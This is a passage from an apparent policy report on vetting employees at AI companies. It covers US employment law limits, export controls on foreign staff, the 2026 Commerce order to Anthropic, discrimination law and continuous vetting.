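Companies also need to drop or delay several other questions that the government asks. Since 2024, California has barred employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance and a few other jobs. Disability law bars employers from asking about psychiatric treatment until they have made a job offer. After that, they can ask health questions only if the questions relate to the job and they ask everyone starting in the same kind of role.

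A company can adopt the government's reporting duties more easily. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (Justia, 2020), a federal rule, requires contractors' cleared employees to report foreign travel and foreign contacts. A company that copies this duty for SenL-3 and above should apply it to everyone in those grades, because singling out employees by birthplace or citizenship could be illegal discrimination.

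### Polygraphs, biometrics and automated scoring

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test. An AI company therefore can't add even a voluntary polygraph to its hiring process, however accurate the test is. The act also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices, so it would probably cover software that scores a candidate's voice for honesty.

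An exemption for investigations might help after a theft, because it lets an employer ask an employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific economic loss, including one from industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must have reasonable suspicion that they were involved and explain this in writing before the test. The employee can stop the test at any time, and the employer can't dismiss anyone on the result or a refusal alone. In California, a private employer also may not make a polygraph a condition of employment, so in practice the employee can say no.

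There are further exemptions for security firms and drug companies, but none for AI developers. Federal agencies can test the employees of some intelligence contractors, as well as consultants with access to top-secret information. The government gives these tests for its own purposes, and a classified contract doesn't allow the company to test the rest of its staff.

California has no general biometrics law as strict as the one in Illinois, where a company needs written permission before it collects a fingerprint or face scan and people can sue for $1,000 or more for violations. The CCPA treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive, which gives staff in California rights to notice and access. A company can use fingerprint scanners at its doors, but it commits a crime if it demands fingerprints as a condition of employment in order to pass them to another employer or third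 party who could use them against the worker.

An AI company might also want a model to read the disclosure forms and score the candidates. Under California civil rights rules that took effect in October 2025, an employer can be liable if an automated system discriminates, and it must keep the system's data for four years. Separate rules under the CCPA apply from January 2027 to software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in hiring and other employment decisions. Companies will have to tell people before using such software, explain its output on request and, in some cases, let them opt out. A company that uses a model only to flag inconsistencies avoids many of these duties if a trained person understands the output, reviews the other evidence and has the authority to decide differently.

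### What companies and government investigators may do

| Check | Main rule | What a company in California may do | What a government investigator may do that a company may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside background report | FCRA and ICRAA | Order one with notice and written consent, and provide copies | Search intelligence and law enforcement files |
| Criminal history | Fair Chance Act | Ask about convictions after a conditional offer | Ask about old arrests and about sealed or expunged cases |
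| Credit report | Labor Code 1024.5 | Order one for managers, people with access to trade secrets and a few other groups | Order one for any clearance applicant, and use banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
| Social media | Labor Code 980 | Read public posts | Little more: federal policy also forbids asking for passwords |
| Political activity | Labor Code 1101 and 1102 | Ask about conflicts of interest, but not control political activity | Ask about ties to groups that seek to overthrow the government by force |
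| Polygraph | Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Request one while investigating a specific loss, under strict conditions | Make one a condition of access to some intelligence work |
| Past cannabis use | Government Code 12954 | Generally nothing | Ask about it and weigh it in the decision |
| Mental health | Disability law | Ask job-related questions after an offer | Put a standard set of questions to clearance applicants |
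| Fingerprints | CCPA and Labor Code 1051 | Use them for door access | Compare them with the FBI's records |
| Automated checks | CCPA and civil rights rules | Use them with notice and safeguards | Run them continuously across government databases |
| Foreign contacts and travel | Privacy and discrimination law | Ask everyone in the same grade | Compare the answers with border and intelligence records |

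Changing employment law would give companies access to only part of the last column, because much of it depends on government records.

### Does disclosure defeat a counterintelligence check?

Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and later co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies and universities defend themselves against economic espionage. In April 2026 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have no way to know whether someone they are hiring is also drawing a salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. In his *Written Testimony* (2026), Lyons called for giving companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. According to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026), he also proposed strong foreign-influence checks for federal contractors.

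He asked Congress to override ICRAA. He argued that the state law "prevents companies from conducting these assessments" because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

His concern about the copy is reasonable. Suppose an investigator notices that a candidate's former laboratory shares an address with a front company. If the candidate works for a foreign intelligence service, that service would learn from the report which connection gave the candidate away, and would give its next candidate a better cover story. The notice itself matters less, because anyone filling in a long form about their relatives and travel already knows the company is checking them.

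But ICRAA doesn't stop companies from making these assessments. The right to a copy applies to reports a company orders from an outside agency, not to its in-house assessments. Even the outside agency can usually keep its human sources confidential. Under section 1786.10 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a person may inspect the agency's file, but the agency needn't reveal sources it used only for that report, apart from public records and commercial databases, unless the matter goes to court. ICRAA's exemption for suspected misconduct also covers the most urgent cases.

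The difficulty is therefore limited to companies that rely on outside specialists to screen people they don't yet suspect of anything. A large AI developer could hire its own investigators, but a start-up with 40 employees may have no practical alternative to an outside firm.

The first argument for telling candidates what a check found is that records contain mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012 that 26 per cent of the 1,001 people in its study found a potentially material error in at least one of their credit reports. Foreign-influence checks may be more error-prone, because many different Chinese names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet. An investigator could easily attribute someone else's military research to a candidate. The candidate could correct this in minutes, but only if told about it.

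Secrecy can also hide bias. An investigator might recommend rejecting a candidate because her parents live in Shanghai, but raise no concern about one whose parents live in Paris. A rejected candidate who never sees the reasoning would struggle to prove discrimination, and executives who see only the recommendation might not notice the bias.

Some of Lyons's own testimony supports giving candidates a chance to answer. He told the senators that researchers in Chinese talent programmes often don't know that the sponsoring organisation works for the Chinese government, and that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of the system. A secret check could show that someone took part in such a programme, but to learn what they knew at the time, the company would have to ask them.

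People denied a government clearance generally have more protection than job applicants would have under Lyons's proposal. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, entitles them to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits. They can also request the documents behind the decision, reply to them and appeal. Officials can withhold classified details, but they don't normally keep the whole case secret. A company holding less sensitive information would find it hard to justify telling a rejected candidate nothing.

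### The proposed remedies

Lyons wants Congress to preempt the state law by passing a federal law that overrides it. Just Security suggests overriding only the procedural requirements in ICRAA and similar laws, and only for defined sensitive AI roles.

Overriding ICRAA alone wouldn't keep the reports secret. FCRA would still require the company to give the candidate a copy of an outside report before rejecting them because of it. When a federal agency is hiring, FCRA lets the agency's head withhold the copy if handing it over would seriously endanger a national security investigation, but private employers have no equivalent power. A preemption law meant to keep the reports secret would therefore also have to amend FCRA and deal with access requests under the CCPA.

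A company might also define sensitive roles to include most of its technical staff, because so many people see the training methods. Congress could prevent this by tying the exemption to a documented grade. It could also let the company withhold only the passages that would expose a source or method, and require it to give the candidate the other facts and a chance to reply. Someone outside the hiring team could review what the company withheld.

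Just Security proposes instead that the government keep counterintelligence-sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. This could build on the vetting help the government offered AI companies in June 2026. It would protect the sources better than any private arrangement, and the company wouldn't have to store a file on its employee's relatives.

But a bare recommendation would be hard for a company to use. In the invented case, the adjudicator could set sensible conditions because they knew about the debts and the brother's job. They couldn't have worked out from "don't grant access" whether a different project or a repayment plan would solve the problem. Several companies might also receive the same advice about an employee, with none of them able to explain it. For the arrangement to be fair, the employee would need a way to appeal to the agency, similar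 to the appeal for clearances.

Congress could loosen some of California's limits without preempting state law. The seven-year rule, the Fair Chance Act and the ban on credit reports all make exceptions, in different terms, for checks that the law or a regulator requires. A federal rule requiring AI companies to run specified checks on staff in the most sensitive jobs could trigger these exceptions. Candidates would still have the right to see the report.

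No such rule exists yet. In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill, S. 5601, that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report their policies on personnel vetting and insider threats. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers companies with contracts worth at least $100 million that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to recertify the information at least every 90 days. The bill would probably leave California's limits as they are, because it would require companies to report their vetting policies rather than run particular checks.

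For now, a Californian company can have its own investigators do most of the sensitive assessment and use outside agencies for routine records. Candidates then have no right under ICRAA to a copy of the in-house assessment, though they may still request one under the CCPA. The company should therefore write each assessment on the assumption that the candidate may read it.

### Offices in Britain and the European Union

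European data protection law applies whether a company does the vetting itself or hires someone else to do it. An employer needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and regulators rarely accept consent as that basis, because someone who wants a job can't freely refuse. The company usually has to show that the check is necessary for a legitimate purpose and that a less intrusive one wouldn't achieve that purpose.

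The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Britain's post-Brexit version of it give extra protection to data on health, political opinions and ethnic origin, and to biometric data used for identification. An employer can process criminal records only where national law allows it. In Britain, most employers can get a basic certificate showing unspent convictions, those the law does not yet treat as lapsed. Several EU countries allow such checks only for particular jobs.

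Candidates in Britain and the EU can ask for a copy of their data, and the employer must usually provide it within a month, even if it used in-house investigators. British law has exemptions for confidential references, for information whose release would prejudice the prevention of crime, and for national security, but an employer must justify relying on them each time. Sending the file to headquarters in California also counts as an international transfer, which requires legal safeguards. A company therefore can't just give its Californian form to staff in London or Paris.

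## Employing and vetting foreign nationals

An employer can ask all staff the same questions, but it must sometimes treat their answers differently depending on nationality. Citizenship and immigration status determine whether the US government can clear someone and whether showing them a document counts as an export. Discrimination law also restricts when a company may reject people for being foreign.

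### How many researchers come from abroad

Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Citing the think tank MacroPolo, it also reports that 38 per cent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

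China's share of AI researchers depends heavily on which researchers are counted. MacroPolo's edition for 2022 put it at 47 per cent of the top fifth of authors worldwide, but 38 per cent of those in that group who worked at American institutions. Just Security reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That figure can't be true of the whole profession, given the size of China's own AI industry, and probably describes a narrower set of conference authors.

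None of these figures measures how many non-citizens work at a particular company. "Foreign-born" includes people who became US citizens decades ago, and "foreign-educated" includes Americans who studied abroad. The counts combine university and company staff but leave out systems administrators, recruiters and others who may have as much access as a researcher. The companies publish no figures of their own. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of its employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese citizens, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026).

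Even an exact count of non-citizens would be of limited use, because each body of law draws its line in a different place.

| Status | Security clearance | Export law | Federal ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, including naturalised and dual citizens | Eligible | Not a foreign person | Protected |
| Permanent resident (green-card holder) | Not eligible, apart from a rare limited authorisation | Not a foreign person | Protected, except for some who delay applying for citizenship |
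| Refugee or person granted asylum | Not eligible, apart from the same authorisation | Not a foreign person | Protected |
| Worker on a temporary visa | Not eligible, apart from the same authorisation | Foreign person | Not protected, though other discrimination laws apply |

### Who can hold a clearance

Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for US citizens. Walsh and colleagues place the citizenship check in the initial screening, before an investigator takes on the case.

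The order allows one narrow exception, which the contractor rules call a Limited Access Authorization. An agency can let a non-citizen with special expertise see classified information for a specific project or contract if there is a compelling reason. The agency must be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life, which is difficult if they spent most of that time in a country that won't cooperate. Under the contractor rules, the sponsor must also show that no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorisation covers nothing above Secret and excludes several categories, including intelligence information.

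The person also can't see anything that the United States wouldn't release to their own country. A British engineer might qualify for useful work on a shared programme, while a Chinese engineer could see almost nothing. The authorisation is therefore of little help to a research team of mixed nationality.

Naturalised citizens are eligible for a clearance on the same terms as people born in the United States, and dual citizens are also eligible. Under SEAD 4, neither holding a second citizenship nor using the rights that come with it disqualifies an applicant by itself. Applicants raise concerns if they hide the second passport, use it to enter or leave the United States, or act in a way that puts the other country's interests first. Before 2017, a current foreign passport counted against applicants, and many had to give theirs up.

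Having family abroad is often a bigger obstacle to getting a clearance than citizenship. Adjudicators consider which country the relatives live in and whether its government tries to obtain secrets from Americans. The appeal board for contractors' clearance cases has held that an applicant with close relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" of showing that they pose no security risk. The engineer in the hypothetical case, an American citizen whose brother works for a state-owned telephone company, could apply for a clearance but might well not get one.

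Britain puts more weight on residence than on citizenship. Its vetting service accepts applicants of other nationalities, though some posts are open only to British citizens. Officials need a history they can check, so the service normally expects five years of UK residence for Security Check, the level that allows regular access to secret material, and ten years for Developed Vetting, the highest standard level. A foreign researcher who has lived in London for a decade may therefore be easier to clear than a British citizen who has just returned from ten years in Dubai.

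### How a conversation becomes an export

Most foreign staff at an AI company will never see classified information. Export law affects far more of them, because it also covers commercial know-how. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing them a screen or answering their question can be enough to count as a release.

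A company can work out whether it needs a licence in five steps:

1. It establishes whether the employee is a foreign person. The visa petition for many skilled workers already requires the employer to certify whether it will need an export licence for them.
2. It asks whether the regulations cover the information at all. They exempt published information and research that the scientists are free to publish, but a company's secret training method is neither.
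3. It looks for the technology on the Commerce Control List, which includes some technology for making advanced chips and some for developing software that breaks into computers.
4. It checks whether that entry requires a licence for the employee's country, meaning the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence.
5. It looks for an exception. If none applies, it seeks a licence and keeps the employee away from the technology until the licence arrives.

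The third step is the hardest for an AI company because a model writes new text for each request, whereas an engineer at an aircraft maker opens a drawing that someone has already classified. According to analysis published in Just Security, some of a model's output can be controlled technology. A foreign employee who tests an unreleased model for help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, might receive controlled information in the answer, and neither the employee nor the company would know beforehand whether it would contain any.

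Weapons technology falls under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers separately. ITAR takes into account every citizenship a person has ever held. Suppose a researcher grew up in China, became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a temporary visa. The Commerce rules treat her as Canadian, but under ITAR, giving her technical data is also an export to China, even if she gave up her Chinese citizenship years ago.

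Once a foreign national has a green card, she no longer counts as a foreign person under either set of export rules. Mint's *AI national security threat* notes that the Saudi engineer whom the FBI arrested at OpenAI in October 2026 had a green card. A company that watched only the people covered by export law would not have given him extra scrutiny.

### The technology control plan

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades, usually through a technology control plan. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

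A senior manager signs the plan and gives someone the authority to refuse access. Badge readers and locked rooms limit physical access to controlled work, and account permissions limit access over the network. The company screens the people who want access, teaches them what they may not share, and audits itself to check whether staff follow the rules.

An AI company has to change the usual information security measures. Other companies can tell who received controlled technology from a log of who opened which file. Just Security recommends that AI companies also record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model may generate controlled information that didn't exist until someone asked for it. These logs would help the company find and report violations, but they would also contain a lot of sensitive research, so the company would need to restrict who can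 read them.

For the screening, Just Security borrows a test from section 126.18 of ITAR. The section deals with foreign companies that lawfully receive American defence technology and employ people from third countries. Such a company can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it can screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include China. The contacts include:

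- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people there
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there
- continued allegiance to the country
- other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology might end up somewhere it shouldn't

Under the section, nationality alone does not bar access, but an employee who has substantive contacts is presumed to pose a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. An American AI company can't use this exemption to release weapons data to its own foreign staff, but it can use the same questions in its own vetting.

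Taken literally, the test would fail almost anyone with family in China. A researcher who calls her mother every week has continuing contact with a Chinese national, and if she flies home each New Year, she travels there regularly. A company that treats each contact as a failure would still end up excluding people by origin. It could avoid this by asking who the relatives are, what they do, whether money changes hands and whether anyone has asked about her work. The same answers from an American-born colleague with a Chinese spouse should lead to the same result.

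Just Security proposes matching the screening to each person's access, much as the Sensitivity Levels do. Most foreign staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of the sanctions lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would be asked the questions about substantive contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny, based on SEAD 4.

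### Licences for individual employees

Where a licence is necessary, the company applies separately for each foreign employee and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk of diversion. BIS can approve the application on condition that the company follows its technology control plan. An executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

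Licence exceptions for partner countries cover some technology, so a company may be able to let a German or Japanese engineer start work without waiting for a licence. According to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. They are therefore the employees most likely to need a licence, and China is the largest source of foreign-trained AI talent.

Licences to share weapons data with Chinese nationals are very hard to get, because ITAR sets a policy of denial for China, under which officials start from refusal whatever the applicant's record. The same policy applies to a researcher who has lived in California for twenty years and has no remaining ties to China as to someone who arrived last month.

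Just Security proposes keeping Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons-related output from a model, such as some biological or nuclear evaluations, while letting them use models for other research. This treats staff differently by nationality, but the regulations require it and it affects few jobs. It can also hinder safety work, because the excluded researchers may include people who know a model well enough to find its most dangerous abilities.

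### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the deemed-export rules to two whole models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and expressly included deemed exports, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)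 reports his stated concern that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

The order was a response to Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and argued that other public models could find the same flaws. Although the bypass had nothing to do with staff, the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees because it covered every foreign person.

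Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its foreign staff also lost access to the models, the company's newest, although some of these employees may have helped build them.

A company can easily establish which of its own employees are foreign persons, because it has already checked their right to work and has often sponsored their visas. With an export record for each employee, it could withdraw access from only the people an order covers. Anthropic described the order as applying to "any foreign national", which in ordinary speech includes green-card holders, but Lutnick's term, "foreign person", excludes them under the export regulations.

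Access was restored in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that he did not mention Fable 5. Formally, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could then use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence but still needed one for the safer Fable 5.

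On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. He listed no promise to change how Anthropic vets its staff.

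### Doubts about the order, and the rule that followed

Mayer Brown questions whether the Commerce Department had the authority it claimed. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

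These objections apply more strongly to customers than to some employees. A customer sends questions and receives answers, while an engineer who maintains the model may be able to read its code or copy its weights. Even if a court had ruled that remote use is not an export, the company would still have had to determine what its engineers could see.

An earlier rule was more lenient toward employees. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to the export control list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

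In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the replacement, which took effect on 19 November and covers advanced chips and foreign companies' remote use of data centres. The replacement removes the control-list entry for model weights without adding a new one. There is therefore no published threshold at which a company needs a licence to give its foreign staff access to a model, but companies can't rule out another letter like the one Anthropic received.

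Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it, using its temporary category for technology that it wants to control before agreeing a permanent entry. Companies could then test each model against these criteria before release and apply for licences in advance, rather than learn without warning that part of their workforce has lost access.

### The opposite risk of discrimination

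Hiring only citizens to avoid export penalties would be illegal in most cases. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with four or more staff to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders, but it doesn't protect workers on temporary visas in the same way. Those workers may still have a claim under Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that courts have applied to discrimination against non-citizens and that also covers the terms of a job.

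Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars larger employers from discriminating by national origin. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that the Act does not in itself prohibit a citizenship requirement, but an employer can't use one to disguise the exclusion of people of a particular origin. A company that refuses sensitive work to American citizens because they were born in China would conflict with this law.

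Both statutes have national-security exceptions. The immigration act allows discrimination by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII lets an employer refuse to employ someone who hasn't met a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. A company can therefore require citizenship for a job that needs a clearance. It can also withhold controlled technology from a foreign person while it waits for a licence.

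A company's own policy, such as one reserving SenL-5 for citizens, doesn't qualify, because no statute or order requires it. Employees can also challenge a company's decision more easily than a clearance decision. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review the government's judgement that someone is not fit for a clearance, but they would review an AI company's judgement like any other employment decision.

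In August 2023 the Justice Department filed a complaint against SpaceX. It alleged that between 2018 and 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and had refused to consider them, wrongly claiming that export law let it hire only citizens and green-card holders. SpaceX denied discriminating and argued in a Texas court that the proceedings were unconstitutional, and the court halted them. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no judge ruled on the facts. Export law treats refugees and people with asylum the same way as green-card holders, which employers can still easily overlook.

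General Motors settled a related case in April 2023 for $365,000. The Justice Department found that the company had combined its export-control check with its check of workers' right to work, and had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport. An AI company should therefore keep the two checks separate and ask only for what each requires.

Favouring foreign workers can break the law too. In November 2023 Apple agreed to pay up to $25 million to settle claims that it had made some jobs harder for Americans and other protected workers to apply for, because it intended those jobs for visa holders it was sponsoring for green cards. Apple did not admit to discrimination.

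### What the China Initiative found

The US government has already tried a security campaign organised around one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. In December 2021 reporters at MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, compiled from court records and the department's announcements. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open. Only about a quarter of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

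Prosecutors had increasingly accused academics of leaving Chinese posts or grants off their forms, and several of these cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after officials at the agency that funded him indicated that he had not been required to disclose the ties at issue.

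The campaign also included prosecutions of real spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to get aircraft-engine secrets from a GE Aviation employee. Investigators built that case on evidence of what he had done, whereas most of the failed academic cases began with a connection to China and an incomplete form.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no evidence of bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. A company that asks all its staff to fill in a long disclosure form can learn from this, because many honest people will leave something out. If the company closely checks only the forms of Chinese employees, it will find only their omissions.

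### Whether suspicion drives researchers away

In the winter of 2021–22, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Their study, published in 2023, reported that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. They also found that departures of such scientists from the United States rose after the China Initiative began.

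People who feel threatened may be more likely to answer such a survey, and those who think about leaving may not leave. The pandemic and better pay in China could also explain some of the departures. Robert Flynn and colleagues used researchers' CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with others, which partly addresses this problem. They estimate that between 2016 and 2019 Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and that those who did were 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards.

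In AI, most established Chinese researchers seem to have stayed in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. High salaries and access to large numbers of chips probably helped. Together, the studies suggest that suspicion deters prospective students more than it drives out established researchers. A company wouldn't notice this loss, because those students never apply.

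All this evidence is about government policy, and most of it is about universities. It does not show how researchers respond when an employer vets them. Someone might accept a long questionnaire if the company gives it to all staff, but leave if only Chinese staff have to complete it.

### Exclude, vet or ignore nationality

After the arrest at OpenAI, Palmer Luckey of the arms maker Anduril and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring American citizens, Infobae reports. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, told Fox News that companies' plans and partnerships are worth stealing even if nobody takes a model. Some officials had also suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order, according to Just Security, which cites The Information.

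The best argument for excluding foreign nationals is that private vetting is weakest at assessing foreign ties. A researcher with parents in Shanghai may be loyal today and face a threat to her family next year. If a company can't measure that risk, refusing to take it is at least a consistent policy.

Citizenship is a poor measure of the risk that a hostile state will coerce an employee through family. A ban on non-citizens would admit a naturalised American whose parents live in a hostile state but exclude a Canadian with no ties to one. To target that risk, a company would have to exclude people by family origin, which discrimination law forbids.

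The low rate of spying among foreign-born residents is another argument against a ban. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born. He estimated the yearly chance that a foreign-born resident would spy at about 1 in 2.2 million, compared with 1 in 13.1 million for people born in the country. This sixfold difference covers only detected spies, and detection depends on where investigators look. Even if working at a frontier AI company made a foreign-born person a thousand times likelier to spy, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 2,200. A company that excluded everyone born abroad would then turn away some 2,200 people to avoid one spy a year. Some officials might accept that if the spy would have taken the weights of the best model, but the company would have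 lost much of the team that built it.

A company could instead ignore nationality wherever the law allows. This is simple and fair to individuals, and it makes sense for the risk of theft out of greed or resentment, since people of any nationality can have those motives. But it doesn't address coercion, because a foreign government can put more pressure on someone whose relatives live under its control. Adjudicators applying SEAD 4 consider such ties even for citizens, and a company with valuable secrets has reason to do the same.

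Individual vetting handles this better than either alternative, provided the company examines foreign ties rather than nationality and asks everyone in a grade the same questions. It also allows a proportionate response, like the adjudicator's in the invented case. Without government help, though, the company knows only what the employee says about their family. For the few jobs with custody of the model weights, it should therefore rely more on technical limits than on its judgment of anyone's loyalty.

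Mulligan has proposed a fast track to citizenship for foreign AI staff, whom she called a national strategic asset. Most green-card holders must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, and people born in China or India often wait years for the green card itself. Faster naturalisation would not change these researchers' family ties, but it would make them eligible for a clearance. If a sponsor had classified work for them, government investigators could then examine the foreign connections that a company cannot.

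## Continuous vetting and monitoring after hiring

A background check covers a person's history only up to the day it is completed, and debts or grievances may develop later. The job itself can also make someone a target for recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, which has little reason to befriend a graduate student until she starts working on an unreleased model.

Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, said in an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report (also published by Mint as *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*) that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust whatever that person does afterwards. This can miss threats that develop over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this argument, but the dates in the OpenAI case fit it. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for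 Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer joined in July 2025 and allegedly hid the recorder in late September 2026, when any check from his hiring would have been more than a year old. Prosecutors later alleged that he was affiliated with the Saudi government, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). If so, a deeper check at hiring could have found the affiliation only if it already existed.

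### How the government replaced repeat investigations

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began in 2018, replaces the US government's practice of reinvestigating staff every five to ten years with continuous vetting. DCSA stopped offering the repeat investigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that answers to the president for the reform. Agencies had nearly stopped scheduling them by then, with 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the spring of 2026.

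The automated checks draw on the seven categories of information that Walsh and colleagues list. A private company has substitutes for some of these categories.

| Category | What a new record might show | What a private company can use |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | A match with a government watch list | Published sanctions lists |
| Foreign travel | A trip the person didn't report | The employee's own reports and the company's travel bookings |
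| Suspicious financial activity | Unusual payments that a bank has reported | Almost nothing, apart from asking |
| Criminal activity | An arrest or a new charge | Court records, within the limits of state law |
| Credit | Missed payments or heavy new borrowing | Credit reports, for staff with access to trade secrets |
| Public records | A bankruptcy or a lawsuit | The same records |
| Information specific to the agency | Concerns in the employer's own files | Access logs and personnel files |

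Databases work less well when the government's information about a person is out of date. In May 2026 DCSA therefore told contractors that everyone enrolled must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) explains that the five years run from the person's last SF-86, and that DCSA expects current answers to save investigators time finding people and correcting old details. This keeps the old system's five-year interval, but the employee now updates a form and doesn't automatically face a new investigation.

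### What clearance holders must report

People with access to classified information also have to report changes in their own lives. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), in force since 2017, sets the rules for officials, contractors and subcontractors. It is meant to make reporting consistent across the government and to get the reports in sooner, according to the Fort Meade Alliance's *FMA March 2024 Personnel Physical Security Trends Briefing* (2024), a presentation for contractors.

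Clearance holders must report private foreign travel in advance and normally need approval for it. They must also report any contact with someone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service, and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or the exchange of personal information. The relationship rule doesn't cover a chat with a tourist, but it may cover a friendship with a foreign colleague that continues after a conference.

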